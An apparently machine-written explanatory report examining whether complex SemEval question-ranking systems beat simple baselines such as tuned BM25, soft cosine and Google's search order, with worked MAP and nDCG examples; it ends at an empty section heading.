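# Do complex shared-task systems beat simple strong baselines? Evidence from ranking contests and language benchmarks

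## Shared tasks, baselines and how rankings are scored

A shared task is a research contest in which teams run their systems on the same hidden test data and the organisers score every entry by one official measure. Researchers in language processing and information retrieval (the study of search) have run such contests since the 1990s, and both fields use the results as evidence of progress. Winning systems often combine many components, and researchers dispute whether they do better than a carefully tuned simple method. The answer depends a good deal on which method the organisers used as the baseline and how they scored the entries.

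### Contests and leaderboards

SemEval, the International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation, is a series of contests on the meaning of text, run under a special interest group of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Researchers apply to organise tasks. For the 2027 round, SemEval expects each task's organisers to check the data, supply a scoring program and a baseline system (the reference method that entrants compare their systems with), run the competition site and write a paper on the task. Entrants write papers on their systems and review one another's.

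In 1992, the US standards institute NIST and the Department of Defense started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which deals with search. As NIST's *About TREC* explains, NIST sends out documents and questions, each team returns the documents its system ranked highest, and NIST pools these lists and judges the documents in the pool. Assessors therefore never read the whole collection and can miss a relevant document that no system returned. Other researchers can use the documents, questions and judgements long after the contest ends. By NIST's own account, retrieval systems became about twice as effective in TREC's first six years.

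The leaderboard is the table of results. *SemEval-2016 Task 3* (Nakov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2016) describes the leaderboard for a contest on question-and-answer forums. Eighteen teams submitted 95 runs, each a complete set of outputs for the test data. In each subtask, a team had one primary run, which counted for the official ranking, and could add up to two contrastive runs, which the organisers scored and listed in the same table without a rank.

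In one subtask, systems had to rank the first ten comments under a forum question. KeLP won with 79.19 out of 100 on the official measure, mean average precision (MAP), and the next four teams scored between 77.66 and 77.16. SUper Team came fifth, but one of its contrastive runs scored 77.68, which would have put it second. A team's choice of which run to make official could therefore move it three places, and significance tests are needed to tell whether a half-point difference means anything. Rankings also depend on the measure. KeLP came only fifth on F1, which scores how well systems label each comment good or bad, and the team that won on F1 came fourth on MAP.

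### Retrieval, reranking and BM25

A system can produce a ranking by retrieval, which searches a whole collection, or by reranking, which only reorders the results of an earlier search, known as the candidate pool. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) describes reranking as a standard approach for forums, where a keyword search collects earlier questions and a trained model sorts them by how closely they paraphrase the new one.

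The two jobs differ greatly in scale. SemEval's comment-ranking systems had ten candidates per question. In RETECO, a 2027 SemEval task on search that requires reasoning about time or a conversation, systems must search the whole collection for each subject area. SemEval's *First Call for Participation* lists a total of 2.16 million documents across 24 areas.

Engineers often combine word matching with neural models. *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (2019) describes a design in which a fast word-matching formula fetches candidate documents and BERT, a neural language model from Google, rescores only those. Later stages can drop documents but not add any, so a reranker can't recover a document that the first search missed.

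The fast formula in that design is BM25, which dates from the 1990s and is still the usual simple baseline for text search. It looks only at which query words a document contains, how often, and how long the document is:

$$\text{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here *f(t, D)* is the number of times the word *t* occurs in document *D*, |*D*| is the document's length and avgdl is the average length in the collection. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. Its usual form is

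$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\left(\frac{N-n(t)+0.5}{n(t)+0.5}+1\right)$$

where *N* is the number of documents and *n(t)* the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million documents, a word that occurs in 100 of them has a weight of about 9.2, and a word that occurs in half of them a weight of about 0.7.

The researcher chooses the two parameters, *k*₁ and *b*. The first, *k*₁, sets how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score. With *k*₁ = 2 and a document of average length, one occurrence counts as 1, two count as 1.5 and ten as 2.5, and the total stays below 3 however often the word is repeated. The second, *b*, sets how much the formula penalizes long documents. At *b* = 0 length makes no difference, and at *b* = 1 the formula corrects for it fully. *Integrating the Probabilistic Models BM25/BM25F into Lucene* (2009) gives *k*₁ = 2 and *b* = 0.75 as the usual values.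 With these, a single occurrence in a document of twice the average length counts as 0.67 instead of 1.

Those defaults do not suit every collection. To tune BM25, a researcher tries many pairs of values on one set of queries, keeps the best pair and then scores it on other queries. *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) searched 40 values of *k*₁ and 19 of *b*, or 760 combinations. Tuning takes little work and is worth doing. *Latent Terms* (2026) still describes BM25 as surprisingly competitive with modern neural methods, especially after tuning for each dataset.

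RM3 runs a first search, treats the top results as relevant, and picks out the words most typical of them. It then adds those words to the original query, with a weight the researcher sets, and searches again. Otero and Parapar (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, still count it as a strong baseline, but warn that a few irrelevant documents among the first results can pull the new query off topic.

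### Scoring a ranked list

Precision at a given rank is the share of results, from the top down to that rank, that are relevant. To get the average precision for one query, take the precision at the rank of each relevant item and average these values. Suppose a system orders ten candidates, and the three relevant ones land at ranks 1, 3 and 6:

$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{3}+\frac{3}{6}\right)=0.72$$

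Now move the item at rank 6 up to rank 2. The item that stood at rank 3 slips to rank 4, so the relevant items stand at ranks 1, 2 and 4:

$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{2}+\frac{3}{4}\right)=0.92$$

Moving up four places added 0.19 to average precision. Moving from rank 10 to rank 6 would have added only 0.07, because the measure depends mostly on the top of the list.

Mean average precision, or MAP, is the mean of these values over all queries. SemEval multiplies it by 100, so that 0.72 becomes 72, while retrieval papers usually leave it as a fraction. Every query has the same weight, however many relevant items it has. The Stanford NLP textbook chapter *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* points out that a single system's scores can easily range from 0.1 on one query to 0.7 on another, so a test needs many varied queries.

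A query with no relevant candidate scores 0 for every system. If a quarter of the queries are like that, a perfect system gets 75, and every gap between two systems is a quarter smaller than on the remaining queries alone. The 2017 forum contest had this problem in a subtask where systems ranked 100 comments per question and only 2.8% of the comments were good. The winner's MAP was 15.46. According to *SemEval-2017 Task 3* (2017), the number of questions without a good comment had risen too much for the scores to be directly comparable with those of 2016.

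Even without such queries, MAP scores from different test sets are not directly comparable. On the ten-comment subtask, the winning score rose from 79.19 in 2016 to 88.43 in 2017, but the score for a random order rose by a similar amount, from 52.80 to 62.30. Good comments made up 41% of the first test set and 52% of the second, so any ordering would tend to score higher on the second.

Average precision can also mislead when it covers only the top *k* results. Some versions divide by the number of relevant items the system found, and others by the number it could have found. *INQUIRE* (2024), a benchmark for image search, gives an example with five results. If only the top result is relevant, the first version gives 1. If the fifth is relevant as well, the score drops to 0.7, so the system loses points for finding more. Dividing by the number it could have found (two, in this example) gives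 0.5 and 0.7, so the score rises as it should. The problem doesn't arise when a system reranks a fixed pool and average precision covers the whole pool.

Two other measures are common. Mean reciprocal rank depends only on the first relevant result. A query scores 1 if that result is at rank 1, 1/2 at rank 2, 1/3 at rank 3, and 0 if the system returned nothing relevant. Both orders in the worked example score 1 because each has a relevant item at rank 1.

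Normalised discounted cumulative gain at *k*, or nDCG@k, is for judgements that come in grades. In the textbook's version, an item of grade *r* at rank *m* adds

$$\frac{2^{r}-1}{\log_2(1+m)}$$

to the total, and the scorer divides the total for the top *k* results by what the best possible order would have earned. A grade of 2 is worth three times a grade of 1, and an item at rank 3 earns half of what it would earn at rank 1. If the three relevant items in the example all have grade 1, nDCG@10 goes from 0.87 to 0.97. The improvement is the same as before, but it now looks half as large as it did in average precision.

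### Baselines and what a gain means

Organisers and authors use three kinds of baseline. The weakest is the trivial baseline, which gives a random order or the same answer every time. Its score is what a system can get without understanding anything, and it can be high. In one 2016 SemEval subtask, so few comments were good that labelling every comment "bad" was right 90.66% of the time and beat nine of the ten teams on accuracy. The official measure was MAP, so this did not affect the teams' ranking. In the 2017 contest's subtask on spotting duplicate questions, most questions had no duplicate, and the organisers adapted MAP to give full marks for a correctly empty list. A program that always returned an empty list scored 98.56 on the Android forum.

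A tuned simple method, such as BM25 with or without RM3, is a more demanding baseline. The best existing system, from either a published paper or an earlier contest, is more demanding still. Researchers call a baseline strong if it is a carefully tuned simple method or the best existing system, and weak if it falls clearly short of that.

Contest organisers have reasons to choose a weak baseline. SemEval asks them for baseline code partly to give newcomers a starting point, and it lists random guessing and always predicting the most common class as typical examples. In the same call for proposals, it also suggests adding a "reasonable baseline" built on a modern language model.

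Baselines that use the same method can differ greatly in strength. The SemEval organisers of RETECO ran the same BM25 program twice on the conversation data they had released for development. It scored 0.18 on nDCG@10 when the query was only the user's latest message, and 0.44 when the query also included the earlier conversation. A new system scoring 0.40 would have more than double the first baseline's score but rank below the second.

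Lin examined one such case, a neural ranking model from a 2018 paper that the article doesn't name. The test collection came from TREC's 2004 contest on difficult queries. The paper compared the model with query likelihood, another word-matching formula, alone and with RM3 added. Lin split the queries the same way, tuned BM25 and RM3 together, and also looked up the best score from the original contest. The neural model's MAP was 29.71 in every comparison.

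| Baseline | MAP | Gain of the neural model |
|---|---|---|
| Query likelihood, from the paper | 24.99 | +4.72 |
| Query likelihood with RM3, from the paper | 28.65 | +1.06 |
| Lin's tuned BM25 with RM3 | 29.73 | −0.02 |
| Best run in the 2004 contest | 33.31 | −3.60 |

The first row shows a 19% improvement, and the third shows none. The last row is a rougher comparison because that run comes from the contest, not from Lin's split of the queries. Lin picked the example to make a point and says it cannot show how common the problem is. Still, the neural model is the same in every row. Lin considers a tuned baseline the minimum and thinks authors should also report the best results that others have obtained on the same data.

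In a reranking contest, organisers can also use the search engine's original order of the candidates as a baseline, which takes almost no work. This baseline is hard to classify because nobody tuned it for the contest, but a company may have spent years developing the engine. In SemEval's question-ranking contest of 2016 and 2017, the engine was Google, and teams had to improve on its order.

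## Contest results: question ranking at SemEval 2016 and 2017

The English data for SemEval's forum contest came from Qatar Living, a site where residents of Qatar ask one another about banks, visas and beaches. In subtask B, each system received a new question and ten older questions that Google had found on the same forum, and had to rank the ten by similarity to the new one. A site that could do this well could send people to a thread that already answers their question.

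Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2016), in *Addressing Community Question Answering in English and Arabic*, give the example of a user who asked, "What are the tourist places in Qatar?" Google's first result was a question about a planned island resort, which the annotators judged irrelevant. A close match, about places for tourists to see, was seventh, and the researchers' system moved it to the top. Ranking is harder when questions use nearly the same words but need different answers, as when one man wants a visa to visit his wife in Qatar and another wants a visa so that his wife can visit him there.

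The 2016 data held 387 new questions with ten candidates each: 267 for training, 50 for development (tuning systems) and 70 for testing. In 2017 the organisers released all of this for training and collected a new test set of 88 questions. Three crowd workers judged whether each candidate was a perfect match, relevant (it covered some aspects of the new question) or irrelevant, and the scoring program treated the first two labels as equally good. Nakov and colleagues report average agreement between workers of 80% on the training data, 74% on the development data and 87% on the 2016 test data. Systems probably misplaced some candidates that people would also disagree about.

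### The 2016 results

Eleven teams entered in 2016. Google's original order scored a MAP of 74.75, higher than five of them. The winner, UH-PRHLT, a joint team from Valencia and Houston, scored 76.70, and the other five teams that beat Google's order scored between 74.82 and 76.02. The last team scored 69.04, far above the 46.98 for a random order.

The entrants did worse against Google's order on mean reciprocal rank, where only two of the eleven teams beat its score of 83.79. UH-PRHLT scored 83.02, so it was slightly worse than Google at placing the first relevant question near the top. Its gain in MAP must therefore have come from placing the second and later relevant questions better.

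UH-PRHLT also had a contrastive run that beat its official one, scoring 77.33, the highest score in the subtask. Franco-Salvador, Kar and colleagues (2016), in *UH-PRHLT at SemEval-2016 Task 3*, explain that the team's three runs differed only in the cost parameter, which controls how heavily the training procedure penalises mistakes. Changing it moved the score by 0.77 points, more than the 0.68-point gap between the winner and the second-placed team. The team could not have foreseen this, because the run that did best on the test data had scored slightly lower than the other two on the development data.

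KeLP, a team from Rome and Qatar, also scored higher with its contrastive runs than with its official one. The official run came third with 75.83, while the contrastive runs scored 76.28 and 76.27, either of which would have taken second place. The team had chosen its official run because it scored a few tenths of a point higher in cross-validation, which means training on most of the labelled data and testing on the rest, in rotation (Filice, Croce and colleagues, 2016, *KeLP at SemEval-2016 Task 3*).

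### What the leading entries were built from

Every team in subtask B had the same labelled examples and the same ten candidates per question, and took the same blind test, which makes their scores easier to compare. SemEval (2016) then released the labels with every team's submissions and scores, so anyone can check or reanalyse the results.

It is hard to tell from the results table why a system won. The entries differed in features, training methods, text cleaning and outside resources all at once, and the table gives each system only one score. To find out which part improved the score, researchers have to remove parts one at a time, and the 2016 papers did this only occasionally.

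UH-PRHLT's entry shows the difficulty. The team gave each pair of questions a set of similarity scores. Some counted shared words, nouns and word sequences. Others used word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. The more unusual scores used BabelNet, a multilingual network of concepts from which the team built a small knowledge graph for each text, and FrameNet, a database of the situations that words typically describe. A ranking version of the support vector machine (a standard method for learning to separate two classes) then combined the scores.

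The graphs and frames set this winning entry apart from its rivals, but the contest results don't show whether they improved its score, because Franco-Salvador and colleagues submitted no run without the graphs or the frames. When the team measured how informative each feature was, plain word sequences came first, ahead of the word vectors and the graphs.

The teams in second and third place, ConvKN and KeLP, both relied on tree kernels. A parser turns each question into a tree that shows its grammatical structure, and a tree kernel measures how many pieces two trees have in common. Both teams marked where the new and old questions shared words, then compared whole pairs of questions with other pairs. A classifier can then learn typical patterns of rephrasing, including some that a count of shared words would miss. ConvKN also had a neural network, but Barrón-Cedeño, Bonadiman and colleagues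 (2016) write in *ConvKN at SemEval-2016 Task 3* that they had time to use it only for ranking comments. The fourth-placed team, SLS from MIT, used neural networks for question ranking and scored 75.55.

ConvKN and KeLP also gave their classifiers Google's rank for each candidate, which seems to have been essential to ConvKN's approach. Da San Martino and colleagues, who included most of the ConvKN team, later tested the parts separately on the 2016 data. Text similarities, tree kernels, and the two combined all scored below Google's order. The system beat the search-engine baseline, by 1.72 points, only when the researchers added Google's rank to the tree kernels.

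### The 2017 results and SimBow

In 2017, thirteen teams entered and ten beat Google's order, which scored 41.85. The top four were SimBow (47.22), LearningToQuestion (46.93), KeLP (46.66) and Talla (45.70). According to *SemEval-2017 Task 3*, LearningToQuestion fed the output of several kinds of neural network into a support vector machine and a logistic regression. Talla combined tree kernels, word alignments and search-style features in a random forest, which pooled the votes of 2,000 small decision trees.

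SimBow, described in *SimBow at SemEval-2017 Task 3* (Charlet and Damnati, 2017), was much simpler. Charlet and Damnati, of the French company Orange, thought the forum posts were too messy for reliable grammatical analysis, so they did none. Their system is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability, and nearly all its features measure text similarity.

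The starting point is cosine similarity. Each text becomes a list of word weights, and the cosine is 0 if two texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Its weakness is that "doctor" and "physician" count as completely different. Charlet and Damnati used a variant, the soft cosine, which puts a table of word relations, *M*, into the formula:

$$\cos_M(X,Y)=\frac{X^{T}MY}{\sqrt{X^{T}MX}\,\sqrt{Y^{T}MY}}$$

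*X* and *Y* are the two lists of weights, and the entry of *M* for two words measures how closely they are related. If every word is related only to itself, the formula gives the ordinary cosine. In one version of *M*, the entry is the cosine between the two words' vectors, set to zero if negative and then squared. If the vectors for "doctor" and "physician" have a cosine of 0.7, the entry is 0.49. Two texts consisting only of "doctor" and "physician" respectively then have a similarity of 0.49, where the ordinary cosine would give 0.

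A second version of *M* deals with misspellings. It counts how many letters one must change, add or delete to turn one word into the other, and divides by the length of the longer word. It then subtracts the result from 1, raises that to the fifth power and multiplies by 1.8. "Licence" and "license" differ in one letter out of seven and get 0.83. Two seven-letter words that differ in two letters get 0.33. The third measure in SimBow is the cosine between the average word vectors of the two texts.

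Charlet and Damnati computed all three measures between different parts of the posts (subject, body, comments), which gave 36 possible features, and added Google's rank as the 37th. They trained the regression on 1,999 question pairs and kept the set of features that did best on the development data and 2016 test set combined. A contrastive run with fewer features scored 47.87, higher than the official run.

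They also reported how each measure does alone, without training on labelled pairs. These scores matter more than the win for the report's main question. In the table, "cleaned" means they removed punctuation and very common words, and "weighted" means rare words count for more, as in BM25.

| Method | MAP, 2016 test | MAP, 2017 test |
|---|---|---|
| Google's order | 74.75 | 41.85 |
| Cosine, raw words | 68.54 | 40.88 |
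| Cosine, cleaned words | 71.05 | 42.80 |
| Cosine, cleaned and weighted words | 75.53 | 44.37 |
| Soft cosine with word vectors from the forum | 77.96 | 45.27 |
| Average word vectors from the forum | 75.77 | 46.99 |
| Official winner | 76.70 | 47.22 |

The fourth row is a decades-old technique with added text cleaning and weighting, which need only a list of common words and some word counts from the forum's archive. It beat Google's order in both years and would have come fifth in 2016 and seventh in 2017. Without the cleaning and weighting, the same formula lost to Google both times and would have come last in 2016.

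The next two rows need more caution. Charlet and Damnati point out that the soft cosine would have won in 2016, and the average vectors would have come second in 2017. But each did less well in the other year, and the team designed its measures after the 2016 test labels were public. An entrant without the test labels could not have known which method to choose. Still, neither method learns from labelled pairs, and both were competitive with systems that combined dozens of trained components.

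### KeLP's old system returns

The best run of 2017 was a contrastive run from KeLP, which scored 49.00, above every official run, including SimBow's. The organisers describe it as the team's system from the year before, but *KeLP at SemEval-2017 Task 3* (Filice, Da San Martino and Moschitti, 2017) shows that it was a modified version. It used a faster tree kernel, left out some features borrowed from the comment-ranking subtask, and had all the 2016 data to train on, including the old test set.

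KeLP's main new idea for 2017 was to prune the grammar trees, cutting the branches that mattered least to the classifier. The team made the pruned version its official entry because pruning had raised the score on the 2016 test set from 75.47 to 78.50. However, the team had also used that test set to decide how much to prune, so the three-point gain came partly from tuning on the test data. On the 2017 questions, the pruned version scored 46.66, which was 2.34 points lower than the version without pruning.

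In its summary, *SemEval-2017 Task 3* calls the results a remarkable improvement over 2016 and puts the best gains over the search-engine baseline (Google's order) at more than 7 MAP points. Only KeLP's contrastive run gained that much, with 7.15 points. The next best contrastive run gained 6.02 points, and the best official run gained 5.37.

The largest gain of 2017 came from what was more or less a 2016 system. Filice and colleagues found that the same unpruned design beat Google's order by 0.72 points on the 2016 test set, and a year later the margin was 7.15 points. The system had about a fifth more training data by then, which may have helped. But the margin grew tenfold while the method hardly changed, which suggests that the test set had changed more than the systems had.

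### Comparing the two years

The winning score fell from 76.70 in 2016 to 47.22 in 2017, but this does not mean that systems got worse, because the test sets differed. Relevant candidates made up 33% of the 2016 test set (233 of 700) and 18.5% of the 2017 set (163 of 880). Questions with no relevant candidate rose from 8 of 70 to 29 of 88. Charlet and Damnati point out that, because of these questions, even a perfect system would have scored only 88.57 in 2016 and 67.05 in 2017.

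With random order as the reference point, we can measure how much Google's order gained and how much the winner added to that gain.

| | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 46.98 | 29.81 |
| Google's order | 74.75 | 41.85 |
| Official winner | 76.70 | 47.22 |
| Perfect order | 88.57 | 67.05 |
| Google's gain over random | 27.77 | 12.04 |
| Winner's further gain | 1.95 | 5.37 |
| Further gain as a share of Google's gain | 7% | 45% |

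By this measure, the 2016 winner added very little to the search engine's ranking, while the 2017 winner added a lot. KeLP's contrastive run added 59%.

The figure jumped from 7% to 45%, though, both because the winner's margin over Google nearly tripled and because Google's margin over random order fell by more than half. The contrast is milder if the winner's gain is measured against the gap between Google's order and a perfect one. That gap was 13.82 points in 2016, and the winner closed 14% of it. In 2017 the gap was 25.20 points, and the winner closed 21%.

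Google's order scored about two thirds of the way from random to perfect in 2016, but only about a third of the way in 2017. Results from SimBow, Charlet and Damnati's system, fit this pattern. When they retrained their official version without Google's rank, its score fell from 79.77 to 78.61 on the 2016 questions but rose from 47.22 to 47.68 on the 2017 questions.

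## What a search engine's ranking measures when it is the baseline

Google did not enter the SemEval contest itself, so the organisers made the baseline by turning its search results into a ranking. Their method affects what a team proved by beating that baseline.

### From a forum question to ten candidates

Nakov and colleagues began with questions that people had already posted on Qatar Living and treated them as new. For each question they took four steps:

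1. They made a search query from the question's subject line, dropping some words if the line was too long.
2. They ran the query on Google, limited to the Qatar Living forum, and collected up to 200 threads.
3. They removed threads with fewer than ten comments and threads whose opening question ran to more than 2,000 characters.
4. They kept the first ten threads that remained, with the first ten comments of each.

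Google's order of those ten threads is the search-engine baseline. The organisers repeated the procedure for the 2017 test questions.

Google's query came only from the subject line of each new question, while the teams could also use the body. In one example from the organisers, the subject line asks for the best bank to open an account. The body adds that the banks seem to want the poster's salary paid in, and that the poster cares about interest rates on loans and credit cards.

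For the candidate threads, by contrast, Google indexes whole web pages, so it matched the query against the comments as well as the older question, and a thread could rank high because of something a commenter wrote. Although the contest was about similar questions, this suited the labels fairly well, because the crowd workers who supplied them also saw the first ten comments and their form asked whether the thread was relevant. Some teams ignored the comments. Da San Martino and colleagues, for instance, compared only the text of the questions.

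The third step also makes the baseline differ from what a person searching the forum would have seen. An older question with only four comments could not become a candidate, even if it matched perfectly.

### The part of Google's work that the score leaves out

Google chose the ten candidates as well as ordering them, but the baseline score reflects only the ordering. By choosing them, Google did most of the work of finding similar questions before the contest began. The organisers released forum data with 189,941 questions for training. A random order of all of them would score close to zero, whereas a random order of the ten candidates scored 46.98 in 2016.

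As in any reranking task, entrants could not add candidates, so a team with a better way to search the whole forum could not demonstrate it. The fixed candidate list also makes questions with no relevant candidate hard to interpret. Nobody may have asked anything similar before, Google may have missed the right thread, or the organisers' filter may have removed it, and the data don't show which.

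The candidates were also harder to tell apart than random threads because all ten had come back for the same query and tended to share its words. Counting shared words therefore probably helped less than it would have in a search of the whole forum.

### A method that nobody else can run

Google does not publish its ranking method and changes it often. The method can draw on links between pages and the behaviour of a huge number of searchers, while the teams had a few hundred labelled questions and the forum's archive, including about 1.9 million comments. But Da San Martino and colleagues point out that Google had not tuned its engine to this forum, whereas every team could train on it.

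The strength of the baseline also varied a good deal between question sets, although the organisers built them all in the same way. On the 2016 development data, a random order scored 55.9 and Google's order 71.3, according to Franco-Salvador and colleagues. That is a gain of about 15 points, compared with 28 on the 2016 test data and 12 in 2017. The 2016 winner had beaten Google by 4.6 points on the development data, more than twice its margin on the test data.

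Data from Da San Martino and colleagues may help explain the difference in 2016. The first of Google's ten positions accounted for a 0.40 share of the relevance in the test set, against 0.21 in the training data and 0.24 in the development data. A system that learned from the training data how much weight to give Google's top result would have given it too little on the test set.

It is less clear why Google did so much worse in 2017. The questions may have been harder, the forum may have changed, or Google may have changed its engine. If the baseline were a method that researchers could run themselves, such as BM25, they could rule out the last explanation by running the same program on both test sets. With Google, they can recompute the baseline's score from the candidate order that the organisers published, but they can't rerun the same engine, tune it, remove parts of it or try it on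 another forum.

### Google's rank as an ingredient

The organisers also gave every team Google's rank for each candidate thread. This rank is the thread's place in Google's original list, before the organisers removed any threads, so the tenth candidate could have a rank well above 10. According to Nakov and colleagues, most systems used some feature based on either Google's rank or a comment's position in its thread.

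Da San Martino and colleagues ran the most informative test of how much the rank helped. They trained each of their models without the rank, with the plain rank (1, 2, 3 and so on), and with the reciprocal rank (1 divided by the rank). The table gives MAP on the 2016 test set, where Google's order scored 74.75. Every model in the table that uses the rank takes it in through a linear kernel, which gives the rank a simple weight.

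| Model | No rank | Plain rank | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarities | 70.70 | 71.99 | 75.15 |
| Tree kernels | 73.98 | 75.34 | 76.18 |
| Both | 73.81 | 75.67 | 76.28 |

With the reciprocal rank, even the text similarities beat Google. The reciprocal rank worked better than the plain rank because it puts more distance between the top positions. Moving from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers it by 0.5, while moving from 9 to 10 lowers it by about 0.01, which fits a search engine whose top result is much more reliable than the rest. With a more flexible kernel, which can learn such a curve, neither version was clearly better. The researchers' best score, 76.47, came from the plain rank with that kernel.

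Systems that used Google's rank as an input did not always score higher than Google's own ranking. Bonadiman, Uva and Moschitti (2017), in *Multitask Learning with Deep Neural Networks for Community Question Answering*, called it "essential" to include the rank, given the resources behind Google's engine. They sorted the ranks into five bands, the last starting at 25, and fed the band into a neural network along with the text. The network scored 73.70 on question ranking, a point less than leaving the candidates in Google's order would have scored. The banding may partly explain this, since the network received the same rank information for every candidate in a band.

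UH-PRHLT, the 2016 winner, may have used Google's rank for this subtask. Franco-Salvador and colleagues write that they added Google's ranking as a feature for subtasks A and C. But subtask A asks systems to rank the comments within one thread, which involves no search engine, so "A" may be a slip for "B". If "A" is correct, the team beat Google using the text alone.

When a system uses Google's rank, its score shows whether Google plus a classifier does better than Google alone. That is a reasonable test, but it is easier than beating Google without its help. Some methods did beat Google without using its rank, including the weighted cosine that Charlet and Damnati tested and a small neural network that González-Garduño, Augenstein and Søgaard (2018) describe in *A strong baseline for question relevancy ranking*. The network's only inputs are 14 measures of the distance between two texts.

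### Subtask C: the search engine inside the winning system

Google's ranking contributed even more to the baseline in subtask C, which the organisers regarded as the main English task. Systems received a new question and the ten threads from Google, and ranked all 100 comments by how well they answered the new question. The baseline kept the threads in Google's order and the comments within each thread in order of posting. In 2016 it scored 40.36, against 15.01 for a random order.

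The organisers expected teams to combine two skills, judging whether an older question resembled the new one (subtask B) and judging whether a comment answered the older question (subtask A). The winner, SUper Team from Sofia University and the Qatar Computing Research Institute, built only the second. Mihaylova, Gencheva and colleagues (2021), in *SUper Team at SemEval-2016 Task 3*, explain that they took the probability that a comment was a good answer to the question in its own thread and multiplied it by the thread's reciprocal rank:

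$$\text{score}(c)=P(\text{good}\mid q_{\text{old}},c)\times\frac{1}{\text{Google's rank of the thread}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives a comment in Google's third thread a 0.9 probability of being a good answer, and a comment in the first thread a probability of 0.4. The first comment scores 0.30 and the second 0.40, so the second ranks higher even though it is probably a bad answer according to the classifier. No comment from the tenth thread can score more than 0.10.

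The final step of this system does not use the new question. Its only information about whether the older question is relevant comes from Google. It still won with a score of 55.41, compared with 52.95 for KeLP's official run. KeLP had trained classifiers for both skills and a third classifier to combine them, and one of its contrastive runs scored 55.58, slightly more than the winner.

*SemanticZ at SemEval-2016 Task 3* (Mihaylov and Nakov, 2019) describes the third-place entry, which scored 51.68 and used the same shortcut. The paper gives the baseline's score as 28.88, which is the figure for the Arabic subtask. The system's gain is 22.80 points over that figure and 11.32 over the correct baseline.

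Nobody measured how much of SUper Team's score came from Google. Mihaylova and colleagues removed their own groups of features one at a time, and the lowest score, 52.51, was still higher than the third-placed team's. They did not remove the reciprocal rank.

Other results suggest the shortcut was sensible. Bonadiman and colleagues trained a network to compare each comment directly with the new question, and also gave it Google's rank. It scored 41.95, barely above the baseline. Adding the text of the older question raised the score to 46.99, and training on all three subtasks together raised it to 49.87. *SemEval-2017 Task 3* cites a separate study that similarly found that the similarity of the two questions and the quality of the comment as an answer in its own thread matter far more than the direct link between the new question and the comment. UH-PRHLT, which had won subtask B, came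 last of ten in subtask C with 43.20.

Nakov and colleagues write that many teams skipped subtask B because it proved too hard, and used the reciprocal rank instead. That was a good decision for a team with limited time, but it meant that a contest designed to test whether systems could connect a new question to old answers rewarded a system that relied on a search engine to make the connection.

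The search engine's ranking was a much weaker baseline in 2017. In subtask C it scored 9.18, about 1.6 times the 5.77 for a random order, compared with 2.7 times the year before. All six teams beat it.

### Arabic: changing the engine changed the contest

In the Arabic contest, subtask D, the organisers swapped one search engine for another. Systems had to rank pairs of medical questions and doctors' answers by how well each pair answered a new question.

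In 2016 the organisers did the searching themselves with Solr, a free search program. They took 1,531 questions from one medical website and indexed about 100,000 question-answer pairs from two others. They ran 21 searches with different versions of the query and the documents, then merged the results with a formula that favours pairs ranked high in many of the lists. The top 30 pairs became the candidates. Other researchers could install Solr and build a similar pool.

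In 2017 the organisers searched one medical site, Altibbi, through Google, using the first 30 words of each question. If that gave fewer than ten results, they tried the first ten words that weren't very common, and then the first five. If there were still too few results, they discarded the question, so the test set contains only questions for which Google found at least ten results. Google often returned the question itself, since it came from the same site. The organisers removed it when that happened and otherwise dropped the tenth result, which left nine candidates for each of 1,400 questions.

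| | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the candidates | Solr | Google |
| Candidates per question | up to 30 | 9 |
| Relevant candidates | 19% | 39% |
| Random order | 29.79 | 48.48 |
| Baseline | 28.88 (order of posting) | 60.55 (Google's order) |
| Best team | 45.83 | 61.16 |
| Best team's gain over the baseline | 16.95 | 0.61 |

Between 2016 and 2017, the best Arabic team's gain over the baseline almost vanished, but the gain over a random order fell only from 16.04 to 12.68. Much of the difference comes from the baseline, which was slightly worse than a random order in 2016 and was Google's ranking in 2017. The last row alone might suggest that Arabic systems had become much worse in a year.

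Only three teams entered in 2017, and only the winner, GW_QA from George Washington University, beat Google. The other two scored 57.73 and 56.69. Unlike the English teams, these teams had no labelled examples from which to learn how far to trust Google's rank, because their labelled training data came from the 2016 contest, which used Solr candidates.

### Bing and the MS MARCO data

A commercial engine can also influence a benchmark without being its baseline. MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset used to train many neural rerankers, consists of queries that people typed into Bing and passages from the web pages Bing returned. Human editors wrote answers from these passages and labeled the ones they used. They could not label a passage that Bing had not returned for the query, however well it answered. In the best-known reranking task built on this data, however, the candidates and the usual baseline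 come from BM25, so researchers can reproduce the ranking they are trying to improve.

### For and against a commercial engine as the baseline

The best argument for using Google's order as the baseline is that a forum can add a Google search of its own pages with very little work, so a new ranking system is worth building only if it does better. This mattered in practice to Qatar Living, which put a system based on the 2016 contest into a test version of its search page.

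Using a commercial engine also keeps a contest from relying on a weak baseline. Without Google in the table, every team in subtask B in 2016 would have looked successful, since even the last was far above a random order. In subtask A, where the baseline was the order of posting, every official run beat it that year, the winner by 19.66 points. The organisers called subtask B hard because almost half of the teams lost to the baseline. But the winners of the two subtasks beat a random order by similar margins, 26 points in subtask A and 30 in subtask B, so subtask B probably looked harder mainly because its baseline was much better.

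The argument about users has a weak point, though, because no forum user saw exactly this ranking. A person who got poor results from searching with a subject line would rephrase the query, and would also see the short threads that the organisers removed.

The engine's secrecy is a more serious problem for research. When a team loses to Google, nobody can tell whether the team's method is worse or Google had better data. A tree-kernel system that scores a point below Google's ranking might still be the best way to compare two questions using only their text. A team that beats Google learns just as little about why, particularly if Google's rank was one of its inputs.

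The engine's order is a good baseline for testing whether a site should add a new ranking system to its existing search. Finding out which method works best requires comparing methods that had the same data, so the engine's order is a poor baseline for that question.

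## A controlled rerun: a small network against the contest winners

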